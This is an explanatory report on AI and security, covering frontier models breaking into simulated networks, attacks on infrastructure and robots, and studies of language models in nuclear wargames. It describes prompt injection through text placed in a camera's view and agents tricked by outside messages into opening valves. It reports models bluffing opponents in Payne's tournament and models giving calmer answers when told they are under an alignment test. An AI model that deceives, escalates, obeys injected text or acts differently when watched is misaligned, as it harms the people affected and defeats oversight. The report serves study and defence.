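Zero Energy simulates a commercial research company, not a power company. To solve it, models had to gain administrator control of the research department's computers. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI's staff spent five months building it without deliberately leaving a way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours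 and cost $168. At that price, 1,000 attempts would cost $168,000, a small sum for an intelligence service.

Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network ran automatic protection software, but no person or AI responded to alarms. A setup error let the models reach protected internal services without breaking through the outer machines, although they still had no passwords. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre therefore warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. It also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

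*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside testing company Irregular, adds results on real software and hardware. The model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the top "Elite" category.

Cooling Tower is the most relevant range for a power station or waterworks. In May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. That is a small sample, compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. AISI describes both older ranges as small, undefended networks on which the attacker already has a foothold. But the result is already old for this field. In February, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and later models beat that trend.

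Simulations may poorly capture how hard it is for an intruder to understand a real plant. To wreck a turbine, an intruder has to know which of thousands of values controls its speed and which protective devices would activate. Engineers who built the plant may need days to work this out from the drawings. The attackers who targeted the S7 controllers read the controllers' memory partly to understand the plants they had found. Language models are good at explaining unfamiliar code and manuals, so AI could save attackers more time in understanding a plant than in breaking into it.

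The strongest public models come with safeguards and monitoring, which a company can tighten if it catches misuse. Nobody can tighten them on an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The National Cyber Security Centre expects models as capable as Astra to become available in open form during 2027. Utilities that take ten years to replace a controller can't wait for new equipment to protect them. But they can take exposed controllers off the internet in an afternoon, which would have made many of the year's attacks much harder.

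### False readings and hidden instructions

When the operator relies on AI, an attacker may also be able to cause damage by changing the data the AI receives, without breaking into a controller.

False readings are an old method of attack. Stuxnet, malware that became public in 2010, played back normal readings to operators at an Iranian nuclear site while it damaged the centrifuges. AI gives attackers more opportunities to falsify data because it uses more kinds of information. A traditional pump controller might read a single level gauge. An AI that coordinates a region's water supply might also use weather forecasts, electricity prices, camera images and repair notes, some of which come from outside the control network. An attacker who alters the forecast could cause the AI to empty a reservoir before a drought.

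If a model understands language, the false information an attacker feeds it can be an instruction. Recorded Future's *Hacking Embodied AI* describes experiments in which researchers steered self-driving systems, drone landings and tracking tasks by placing text in a camera's view, without tampering with the software. A drone inspecting power lines could, in principle, encounter such text on a pylon. Recorded Future gives no case of an enemy using this method against infrastructure.

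Physics offers a good defence against false readings. Suppose 100 litres of water a second flow into a tank and 60 flow out. The tank gains 40 litres a second, or 24 cubic metres in ten minutes. If its floor measures 200 square metres, the level should rise by

24 / 200 = 0.12 metres.

If the level gauge shows no change, at least one of the three instruments is wrong, and a few lines of hand-written code can trigger an alarm. To evade this check, an attacker has to falsify the readings so that they agree. That is much easier if all three instruments report through one server that the attacker controls than if they report by separate routes. The check is also useless if the operator lets the AI override it.

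CISA and its partners advise operators to avoid giving AI agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems. Letting an agent that reads outside messages open valves is a clear example of the risk, because an attacker could send a message that tricks the agent into opening them.

### Robots that can infect each other

An attacker who hijacks a robot can use its cameras, microphones and motors inside a building. Recorded Future describes several demonstrations of such attacks on robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. In 2025 researchers found an undocumented way to reach Unitree's Go1 robot dog over the internet. Others found that a flaw in the wireless setup of several newer models let anyone within radio range take full control. One hijacked robot could then take over others nearby, so an attacker might need to get close to only one.

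Researchers also found that Unitree's G1 humanoid sent sensor and status data to outside servers every five minutes without notifying its owner. This could be careless design rather than espionage, since many consumer gadgets send data to their makers. The distinction matters less in a weapons factory, where a foreign government might obtain a map of the building either way.

Real attacks on robots have been minor. Recorded Future gives the example of a hacker who made Ecovacs robot vacuum cleaners shout obscenities. Recorded Future considers a major incident almost certain within the next decade, but it sells threat intelligence, so it benefits if customers agree.

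The company describes an imaginary munitions maker that buys 100 cheap humanoid robots from abroad. Someone outside the fence sends a command to one robot, which enters a restricted area, and nearby robots follow it. Nobody is hurt, but the owner withdraws all 100 robots to inspect them, and production stops for weeks. An enemy could cause the same stoppage just by revealing that the flaw exists. A factory with two makes of robot would lose only half its machines, and one that still employed people who knew the work would recover faster. But China makes most of the world's humanoid robots, so a second supplier from another country may be hard to find.

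### Suppliers with a key to the door

An attacker who breaks into a supplier may be able to reach all of its customers. In October 2026 attackers with ARTEX compromised ConnectWise Cloud Backup, ordinary business software that stores copies of companies' data. The FBI said this gave access to more than 2,250 customer accounts, while Microsoft described attempts to sign in to that many. The NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA note in their warning about Siemens controllers that plant owners may not realise how exposed they are when outside contractors have remote access.

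An attack could also come from the supplier. Solar inverters, which convert the output of panels into current that the grid can use, often stay connected to their manufacturers for updates. Reuters reported in May 2025 that American experts had found undocumented communication devices, including cellular radios, in some Chinese-made inverters and batteries. These could be backdoors or badly documented maintenance parts. Reuters also reported that in November 2024 someone in China remotely disabled inverters in the United States and elsewhere, apparently over a commercial dispute. Nobody has shown a military purpose, but a state that could give orders to the manufacturer could disable inverters the same way in a war.

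AI makes a supplier's updates harder to check. An engineer can compare two versions of a hand-written program line by line, but retraining a model changes millions or billions of numbers, and inspecting them won't show whether the new version behaves badly under a rare condition the supplier chose. Buyers can test the model before they install it, but they would have to guess the condition. They are safer if independent hardware limits what the model can do. The appeals court that ruled against Anthropic treated a supplier's power over its model as a security risk even though the company is American. An operator with a foreign supplier has less legal protection and probably less information.

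### Spying or preparing for war?

States often break into infrastructure long before any attack. The best-known example is Volt Typhoon, Microsoft's name for a Chinese state-sponsored group. In February 2024 US and allied agencies reported that the group had kept access to some American networks for at least five years. ExecutiveGov's *CISA, FBI, NSA Flag China's Integrity Tech Cyber Threat* reports that in October 2026 Chris Butera of CISA said actors linked to Beijing were embedding themselves in infrastructure, including operational technology, "with the aim of disrupting critical functions at a future time of their choosing". China has denied involvement with Volt Typhoon.

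Gaining access to a network in advance of an attack is called pre-positioning. It looks much like espionage until the saboteur sends a harmful command, because spies and saboteurs both have to get in, stay hidden and learn how the network works. In the Siemens controller case, the US agencies listed "reconnaissance, capability testing, or pre-positioning" as possible reasons for the attackers' activity, then concluded that the attackers were probably preparing to cause disruption.

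An intruder's choice of target can help to distinguish spying from preparation for sabotage. A small town's water utility holds few secrets, so a foreign intruder who stays in its network for a year is more likely to be preparing to disrupt the pumps than stealing files. U.S. agencies used this kind of reasoning about Volt Typhoon in 2024. It is harder to apply to a substation outside a naval base, where an intruder might want to collect load data or open the breakers.

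Now suppose that two countries are in a crisis and one finds the other's access in its power grid. Its officials had thought there was a 10% chance that the rival was about to attack. If it is, they would have a 90% chance of finding such access. If it is only spying, as it has for years, they would still have a 60% chance. Bayes' rule, which says how far evidence should change a belief, gives the new chance of attack as

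(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 14%.

The discovery should barely change their minds. But if the officials wrongly believe that ordinary spying would leave such access only 10% of the time, the same calculation gives 50%. In the first section's example, automated infrastructure lowered the point at which striking first looks better to about 33%, so the country would pass that point only if officials misread the intrusion. The probabilities are invented, but they show why leaders benefit from knowing how much foreign access their engineers find in normal years.

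Engineers search hardest for intrusions when tension is high, so they may find a five-year-old one when leaders are already asking whether war is near. That timing makes leaders more likely to mistake it for a sign of imminent attack. Removing the intrusion could also alarm the rival, who would lose an option that took years to prepare and might be tempted to use its other intrusions before they are removed too.

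AI could make states more or less likely to misread an old intrusion as a sign of imminent attack. If AI agents can break into a utility in hours, a state has less need to plant access in peacetime, so there would be fewer old intrusions to misread. A fresh intrusion found during a crisis would then be more alarming. But AI also lets defenders search many networks at once, which could turn up dozens of intrusions on the same day.

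AI may also make attacks harder to attribute. French investigators connected the freezer attacks to Iran through the servers that the hackers used, the pattern of earlier intrusions and traces of Farsi. A model can write code with comments in any language, so that last clue is now easier to fake. Governments have so far responded to such attacks with some restraint. France, for example, threatened sanctions, and its prosecutors sought arrest warrants. But nearly a month passed between the attack and the accusation, while leaders in a nuclear crisis might have to decide within an hour.

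### Weeks to months on their own

On 5 May 2026, CISA launched CI Fortify, guidance for utilities and other infrastructure operators in a conflict. Under the guidance, operators should assume that enemies already have some access to their control networks and that they can't rely on the internet, telephone companies or suppliers, according to JP Castellanos of the security company Binary Defense, writing in the trade magazine POWER.

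The guidance covers isolation and recovery. An operator isolates its control systems by disconnecting them from business networks and outside companies, while continuing to serve priority customers, including military sites. It should be able to keep up "safe operations for weeks to months while isolated". It recovers by restoring damaged systems from backups or running the equipment by hand. CISA warns that even recovery may depend on outside connections, because some industrial software won't start until it has contacted a licensing server.

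Whether an operator that depends on AI could disconnect from outside networks and keep running depends mostly on where the AI runs and what it controls. If the model only forecasts demand, the operator loses some efficiency when it disconnects and can fall back on cautious fixed rules. If the model balances the grid from a distant data centre, it stops working when the operator cuts the connection. An enemy could cause the same failure by bombing the data centre.

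Running the model on the operator's own computers would only partly solve the problem. Without outside weather and market data, the model would have to make decisions with less information than it had in training. War would also change the pattern of demand as factories closed and people fled, and the supplier couldn't retrain the model to match. After a month, an AI that was reliable in peacetime could become as inaccurate as the one that misjudged the transformer's temperature. Operators whose AI security tools run in the cloud would lose those too.

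The operator of a virtual power plant can't isolate its 100,000 car chargers and still control them, because they belong to customers and communicate over home internet connections. The best it can do is decide beforehand how a charger behaves when it loses contact. For instance, each charger could wait a random amount of time and then charge slowly, so that they don't all start together.

The other limit is the number of trained staff. Keeping one person on duty for all 168 hours of a week takes 4.2 employees working 40 hours each. If a utility's internal communications failed as well and it had to staff 30 normally empty substations, it would need 126 trained people. A company that had automated for years to save on wages would be unlikely to have them. Small water utilities are already short of staff and money, according to the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks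 in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems*, and their workforce is ageing. The employees closest to retirement are often the ones who remember how to run the plant by hand.

The attacks of the past year give some grounds for optimism. Poland's wind and solar farms kept generating power after they lost contact with the grid operators, and Minnesota's water operators switched to manual control. But both had equipment that could run without a central AI, and neither had to operate that way for weeks.

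Operators would also have to disconnect early. MeriTalk cites research by the security company Elastic, which found that attackers began using stolen passwords an average of eight minutes after the first infection. If a utility needs an hour to isolate itself safely, it has to start before the attack, acting on a warning. A rival that saw an entire country's utilities disconnect in one evening might conclude that the country was about to start a war. Regular exercises would make disconnection less alarming and show each utility what stops working without outside connections. A mild spring weekend would be a good time for an exercise, because demand is low and a mistake would do little harm.

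## Do AI models escalate when they play or advise leaders in a crisis?

AI models often escalate when they play leaders in a simulated crisis, sometimes as far as nuclear war, but how often they do so depends heavily on the design of the test. For example, two experiments published in August 2026 tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The model launched nuclear weapons in at least 93% of runs in one experiment and recommended using them less than 2% of the time in the other. The experiments give armed forces good reason to distrust AI advice in a crisis, but they do not show how often a model would escalate in a real one.

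Most of the evidence comes from wargames, in which players act as opposing leaders in an invented conflict. Researchers have long used wargames to study nuclear war because there has never been a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons.

### The first experiments

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had each of five language models run eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Every day each country chose from 27 kinds of action, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. Stanford HAI's policy brief on the experiment, *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024), reports that all five models escalated in hard-to-predict ways and that some used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base was the worst, according to Elbaum and Panter's *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). It was also the only model that had not gone through reinforcement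 learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it to give more of the kind those people prefer.

The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with human experts, which most such studies do not do. They had 214 national security experts play through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then put the models through the same crisis, which offered no nuclear options. The models broadly agreed with the experts, but they could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario significantly affected their choices.

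### Payne's tournament

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran the best-known experiment and summarised it in *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026). GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games over 329 turns, 18 against each other and three against themselves. In each game, the models led two fictional nuclear powers based loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a much larger army.

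In each turn, both players go through the same steps:

1. The model assesses the crisis, the opponent's honesty and its own skill at forecasting.
2. It predicts the opponent's next move.
3. It announces publicly what it intends to do.
4. It privately chooses an action, which can differ from the announcement.
5. The simulation reveals both actions together. The player who chose the more escalatory action gains territory, in proportion to the gap between the two. A lead of five points wins the game.

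The players choose from a ladder of 30 options. Eight are concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. One returns all forces to where they started, 11 apply diplomatic, economic or conventional military pressure, and 10 involve nuclear weapons. Payne gave each option a number that the models couldn't see. The number is 125 for announcing that nuclear weapons are "under consideration", 450 for a first strike on a military target, 850 for a threat against cities, and 1,000 for destroying them.

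The simulation also includes accidents, which always escalate. When a player chooses a nuclear option, the simulation has a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with one that is one to three rungs higher. The affected player learns that this was an accident, but the opponent sees only the harsher action. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, and no model told its opponent about one.

None of the models chose any of the eight concessions in any game. Their mildest move was to return to the starting line, which made up about 7% of their choices. Nuclear pressure also seldom made an opponent back down. Opponents de-escalated 25% of the time after a nuclear move of any kind, including an announcement. Payne's essay gives that figure for the use of battlefield weapons, but the detailed results show 18% in one count and 14% in another.

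The models also misled each other. At low levels of the ladder, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, which built trust. In the range where nuclear threats begin, it went further than it had announced in 70% of its moves. Gemini's actions matched its announcements only half the time.

Three games ended in all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it deliberately in one. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a slightly less extreme action, and an accident escalated it to all-out nuclear war.

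### The reversal under deadlines

Nine of the games had no deadline beyond a general limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the deadline would win. Half of these 12 ended well before the deadline because one side had taken a five-point lead. The results below exclude games that models played against themselves.

| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
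|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 tried to avoid escalation and slowly lost. When there was a deadline, it took advantage of the trust it had earned through restraint. In one game against Gemini, it announced a forward deployment of nuclear weapons on turn 17 and carried it out. On turn 18 it announced a nuclear threat but launched only a conventional offensive, so Gemini treated the threat as a bluff and predicted another conventional attack. On turn 19, GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of several nuclear strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets". An accident then turned the campaign into all-out war.

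The reversal is probably not luck, although the sample is small. GPT-5.2 won six of its 12 games against other models, but none of the four without a deadline. If the six wins had been spread randomly across the 12 games, the chance of that happening would be about 3%.

The games with deadlines also gave the players more alarming stories. One said that whoever struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation. Another said that losing would mean the end of the government and that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. Running the same story with and without a deadline would separate them.

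A deadline also changes which moves make sense in the game. On the last turn, a player that is slightly behind gets the same result as one that has lost everything, so a nuclear strike with even a 10% chance of winning is worth trying. Real leaders have to deal with the consequences afterward, including retaliation.

### What does the 95% count?

People have used the tournament's most quoted figure, 95%, to describe two different things. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses it for games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, which can be as mild as the announcement at 125. Later on the same page, Payne uses it for games that "saw tactical nuclear use", meaning strikes on military targets. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* reports that nuclear weapons were used in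 95% of the games.

Both figures come from Payne's results, and both correspond to 20 games out of 21. The figure for nuclear use is less reliable because it appears to count every game in which a player reached rung 450 or higher. Two of the rungs above 450 are only threats, one against cities at 850 and a "final warning" at 950. Payne mentions three cases in which a player made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. The count also seems to include rungs that players reached by accident. A model could therefore have deliberately fired a nuclear weapon in fewer than 20 games.

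Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* gives different numbers, about 75% for tactical use and about half for threats of strategic strikes. It may have counted players instead of games. Payne's results for each model imply that 32 of the 42 players (two per game), or 76%, reached 450 and 18, or 43%, reached 850. Gemini voluntarily chose all-out war, although the article says no model did.

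A count of games makes the models look more eager than a count of moves does. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique posted on an online forum, points out that even the most aggressive model chose tactical use or something higher in at most 11% of its moves. The average game had about 31 moves. If each had an independent 10% chance of being nuclear, the share of games with at least one would be

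1 − 0.9^31 ≈ 96%.

A model can be restrained on nine moves out of ten and still use nuclear weapons in nearly every game. For a real crisis, the number of games with nuclear use arguably matters more than the number of moves, since one nuclear strike is enough to cause a catastrophe.

### Is it the model or the game?

The rules of Payne's game reward escalation. A player that concedes loses ground unless the opponent concedes even more. Nuclear fighting wears down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths don't affect the score. A person trying to win would also have little reason to use the eight concessions. The models' failure to use them shows that the models were playing to win, but it is weak evidence about what they would do if a concession could save something they had reason to value.

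The rules don't explain everything, because the three models behaved differently under the same rules. GPT-5.2 kept avoiding escalation in the open-ended games, even though this made it lose every game against the other models. Payne suspects, though nobody outside OpenAI can check, that training on human feedback gave it a preference for restraint that a deadline could override.

League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, got a very different result with a looser game. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, they describe a border crisis between two nuclear powers in which AI players set their own aims and wrote their own moves instead of picking from a menu. The players found ways to avoid war, even after the researchers gave one side extra tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers then told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms,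 the players used nuclear weapons.

League and Dawson suggest that the escalation may come from the goals the game sets. They don't claim to have settled the matter, because they ran each version only a few times and their game differed from Payne's in at least two ways. They estimate that separating the effect of goals from that of menus would take a few hundred runs with one model, which is a small project by the standards of AI research.

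In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, nuclear wargaming specialists Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie (2026) suggest that the texts models learn from are a likely cause of escalation. They point out that the classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and that much less has been written about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed. Officials express their doubts in private, so models can't learn from them. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why League and Dawson's players found peaceful ways out until they received a goal. Models may learn arguments for escalation from the texts, but whether they use them may depend on the goal they are given.

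Some of the most striking statements Payne quotes from the models partly reflect the game's instructions. The game described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and prone to dramatic gestures, and Gemini wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was "a tool, not just a trait". Payne had each model play both leaders and found that its general style persisted, so the role wasn't the whole explanation.

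### Newer tests and real countries

Several later studies test related questions, but none reruns Payne's game with newer models. The largest, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), comes from CSIS and the Pentagon supplier Scale AI. The researchers asked eight models to recommend what a real country should do in 151 situations, 76 of them about escalation. In those 76, the models could choose no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The researchers asked every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers in all.

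Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers about escalation. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model. These results aren't directly comparable with Payne's tournament, where models looked far less restrained. Jensen and colleagues asked for one decision at a time, while Payne's players reacted to each other over many turns and had a game to win.

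The models' choices also varied by country. On average, they chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons 31% of the time for North Korea and about 10% of the time for the United States. Jensen and colleagues warn that this isn't necessarily bias, since countries have different nuclear doctrines. Still, an American staff that used one model both for advice and to predict its enemy could expect North Korea to threaten or use nuclear weapons about three times as often as the model would advise the United States to. A wrong prediction could make the staff more willing to strike first. Payne used fictional countries, so that study can't show effects like this.

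The wording and even the language of the question can matter as much. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a test in which three Claude models launched nuclear weapons in 52 of 180 English runs but only 5 of 180 Japanese ones, in scenarios where their side was not desperate. GPT-5.2 and three other models launched in nearly every run in any language, and GPT-5.2's rate never fell below 93%. Jensen and colleagues found a rate below 2% for the same model, so the difference must come mostly from the scenarios and the choices on offer.

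*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) also reports a framing effect, in a game about American pressure on Greenland. Eight models chose escalatory actions 10.7% of the time in the basic version and 28.6% when the researchers framed the situation around coercion. The rate rose for all eight, though only barely for Claude Opus 4.7.

### Calming a model with a sentence

If wording can make models more aggressive, it should also be able to calm them. Elbaum and Panter tested this in a simplified version of Rivera and colleagues' game. They used one small model, Mistral-7B, because it had little safety training and they expected it to escalate readily. The game scores each country's actions from −2 for peaceful steps such as disarmament to 60 for nuclear escalation.

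One of their methods was to lower the model's temperature, a setting that controls how often it picks unlikely words. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 a model is 20 times as likely to write "negotiate" as "attack". At 0.5 that ratio is squared, to 400. Rare and drastic choices mostly disappear, as long as the model's most likely choice is peaceful. If its most likely choice is to attack, a lower temperature makes an attack even more likely.

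The other method was to add fewer than 50 words to the instructions. Elbaum and Panter ran the game ten times for each version, with these average scores:

| Version | Escalation score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original, temperature 1 | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Short summary of research on escalation | not given | −8% |
| Model first writes about balancing aims and risks | 4.61 | −28% |
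| Model first writes about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | −57% |

These are large effects for such simple changes, but the countries still escalated somewhat over the 14 days in every version. The version that asked for ideas about de-escalation also had no nuclear actions. The original had only about six across ten games, though, so this difference is based on very few events.

Elbaum and Panter's results are too narrow to support their conclusion that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They tested one small model in one game, and the game didn't measure whether countries achieved their aims, so a country that gave in to everyone would get an excellent score. In Payne's game that country would lose. A useful adviser has to avoid needless escalation without giving up things that matter, and neither game measures both. The results also show that a user can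 steer the model, so an officer who wanted an aggressive plan could add a sentence that pushed the model toward escalation.

Telling a model that it is being tested can also make a safety test misleading. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 recent models how willing they would be, from 0 to 100, to start a war with given prospects and costs. The average answer was about 21. When the prompt began with a sentence telling the model that this was a test of its alignment with human values, the average fell to about 7, and all 20 models became less willing. One Google model's answer fell from 27 to almost zero.

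The extra sentence also changed which factor most influenced the models' answers. That factor was the chance of success for 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, and civilian casualties for 12 with it. The change occurred mainly because success and public support had less influence, and there was only weak evidence that civilian casualties had more. An armed force that ran an obvious safety test before buying a model could therefore see much calmer behaviour than its staff would get in daily use. Chupilkin recommends testing models both with and without such cues.

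### From playing a leader to advising one

Payne doesn't expect anyone to give a chatbot control of nuclear missiles. Payne told Axios that models already advise human strategists and shape their discussions, and will do so more as they improve. This makes the tournament relevant to systems such as the Pentagon's Agent Network, which gives commanders options. But a model playing a leader makes the final decision, while people advised by a model can reject its suggestion, ask for alternatives or consult someone else.

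Measuring an adviser's effect requires people. Suppose that commanders without AI would make a nuclear threat in 5% of crises and that a model recommends one in 20%. If the commanders simply follow the model in three crises out of ten and ignore it in the rest, the rate becomes

0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 20% = 9.5%.

That is nearly double, even though the commanders usually ignored the advice. If the alarming advice made them more careful instead, the rate could fall below 5%. The numbers are invented because none of these studies gives the real ones. To get them, researchers could have many teams of officers play the same crisis, half with an AI adviser and half without.

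Inconsistency is a particular problem when models advise leaders. Jensen and colleagues found that a model gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the questions about escalation. For 24% of the questions, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, and ten staff officers each ask it the same question, there is an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) that at least one of them gets that recommendation. An officer who already favoured a threat could also keep asking until the model recommended one, then present the answer as independent support.

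It is also hard to say whether models are more warlike than people, since Payne's design had no human players to compare them with under the same rules. Comparing the models with real countries, none of which has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, makes the models look very bad but is unfair. People in wargames know that nobody will die, and according to League and Dawson, games push human players towards action too.

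*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, March 2026) compared models with people, though mostly on milder choices. It gave six models the same briefings and options that student teams had received in four crisis exercises, on subjects such as Taiwan and the Arctic. In the first round, the models picked the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time. Three of the exercises had a second round, in which agreement fell to between 16% and 33%. Both the students and the models chose more severe actions as the crises went on, so escalation isn't unique to AI. However, the students weren't experienced officials, and each exercise lasted at most two rounds.

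Panda and Reddie go further, arguing that games between AI models are weak evidence of how humans would fight a nuclear war, because wargames exist to study human judgement. They would rather have AI write scenarios, help the people who run games and analyse what the players said afterwards. League and Dawson answer that teams of people and AI may make future decisions, in which case the AI's behaviour is worth studying too. Both positions are reasonable, and both pairs of writers agree that a game played only by models can't substitute for a human crisis.

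In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article for the British defence think tank RUSI, Leo Keay argues that the main effect of AI will be on how people think about nuclear war. Keay describes hundreds of simulated conflicts over Taiwan and elsewhere. Countries tended to use nuclear weapons first when they were about to lose a campaign, well before their survival was at stake. The strikes usually stayed limited, and most wars ended in stalemate or bargaining. Keay thinks such simulations could show leaders many more ways a crisis might develop than a few war games played by people can, and so make them less confident in any single plan.

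Simulations could also make a nuclear strike more likely. A planning staff that watched nuclear strikes stay limited in hundreds of simulations might come to believe that they would stay limited in a war, and so become more willing to order one. Keay gave the model material that included doctrine and findings from wargames, then took its agreement with human exercises as support for the results. That agreement is weak evidence if the model had already been given similar conclusions. Running the same model a thousand times measures its behavior more precisely but doesn't remove its biases.

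## Could automated systems start or widen a war that nobody chose?

Automated systems could plausibly start or widen a war that nobody chose, but no war is publicly known to have begun this way. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) finds that armed forces have too little experience with AI in nuclear systems to settle empirically whether it makes war more likely. The debate therefore relies on analogies, simple models and a few games.

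It could happen in two main ways. Automated defences might react to each other so quickly that fighting is well under way before anyone can stop it. Or leaders might start the war themselves, because they fear that an enemy who struck first would leave them unable to respond.

### From flash crash to flash war

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and then largely recovered within minutes. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010), by the staffs of two market regulators, explains the crash. At 2:32 p.m. an investment fund's computer program began selling "E-Mini" contracts, whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. Drum (2010) puts the sale at $4 billion.

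The fund's program set its selling pace by trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed programs at other firms bought contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. That raised the volume, so the fund's program sold even faster. In one 14-second period, the high-speed firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Each program followed its instructions, and the regulators found no sign that anyone had tried to cause a crash.

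Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), thinks something similar could happen between armies. He calls it a "flash war" in *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018).

Suppose countries A and B both let software defend their military networks and allow it to disable foreign computers that seem to be attacking. During a tense week, A's software misclassifies a routine scan as an attack and disables a server in B. B's software classifies this as an attack and disables a server in A. If officers take 30 minutes to review each reply, ten replies take five hours, which is enough time for someone to call the other government. If the software replies every 10 seconds, ten replies take 100 seconds and are over before an officer who needs five minutes to understand the first alarm can intervene.

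The rule an automated system uses to choose its replies determines whether an exchange escalates. If each reply is 50% stronger than the last, the tenth is about 58 times as strong as the original act (1.5^10). If each is 20% weaker, the tenth has only about a tenth of the original strength (0.8^10), and the exchange dies out before anyone has noticed it. Speed alone doesn't make the replies harsher, but it determines whether people can correct a bad rule in time.

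In RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), Burgess Laird describes the danger of programming a weapon to exploit every tactical opening. If an enemy reduces its attacks to make room for talks, the weapon might treat the lull as a chance to attack harder.

A flash war also requires automated responses that strike the other side, and many of the defences that most need machine speed don't do this. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (2018) gives the example of the Phalanx, a last-ditch defensive gun on US Navy ships, where a human supervisor's reaction time can become a liability. But a gun that shoots down an incoming missile does no damage to the enemy's territory, and neither does software that disconnects its owner's infected computer. The riskier systems are those that strike back at the source, such as software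 that disables foreign servers or a battery that automatically fires on whoever launched the missile.

### Where the comparison breaks down

An automatic safeguard at the exchange ended the flash crash by stopping E-Mini trading for five seconds at 2:45:28 p.m. During the pause, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, some of the selling pressure eased and more buyers appeared. Prices then stabilised and began to recover, although the fund's program kept selling until 2:51. The pause worked without anyone having to find the program that had set off the crash.

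This worked because everyone was trading E-Minis on one exchange, whose owner could stop them all at once. Two hostile armies have no shared operator, and Scharre acknowledges that battlefields lack such circuit breakers. Markets can also reverse some of the damage. PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report* notes that exchanges cancelled nearly 21,000 trades afterwards, but the sinking of a ship can't be reversed. A flash war would therefore be much harder to stop and reverse than a flash crash.

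In other respects, a runaway exchange is less likely in war than in financial markets. A trading program can buy and sell thousands of times a minute at almost no cost, whereas a missile battery runs out of missiles and a ship may need hours to reach its target. The analogy is therefore strongest for cyber operations, where replies are fast and cheap, and weakest for the ground and naval forces that cause most of the deaths.

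A country could build safeguards into its own automated systems without waiting for its rivals to do the same. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania suggests adapting circuit breakers to military AI. In a tabletop game run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution, experts considered safety rules for drones and unmanned vessels and concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt such rules even if China refused to, or agreed and then cheated (Breaking Defense, 2024).

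The usual objection is that a country with a brake would lose to one without. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, considered rivals who hand decisions to machines and asked, if "their decisions are bad, but they're faster, how would we respond?" (quoted in Rodriguez's introduction to an interview with Scharre). The objection is strong against a brake that switches off a country's defences, since an enemy could trigger the pause and attack during it, but much weaker against a limit on counterattacks. A's software could keep blocking intruders at full speed but need an officer's approval before it disabled a second foreign server, which would slow only A's retaliation.

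### The fear of being struck first

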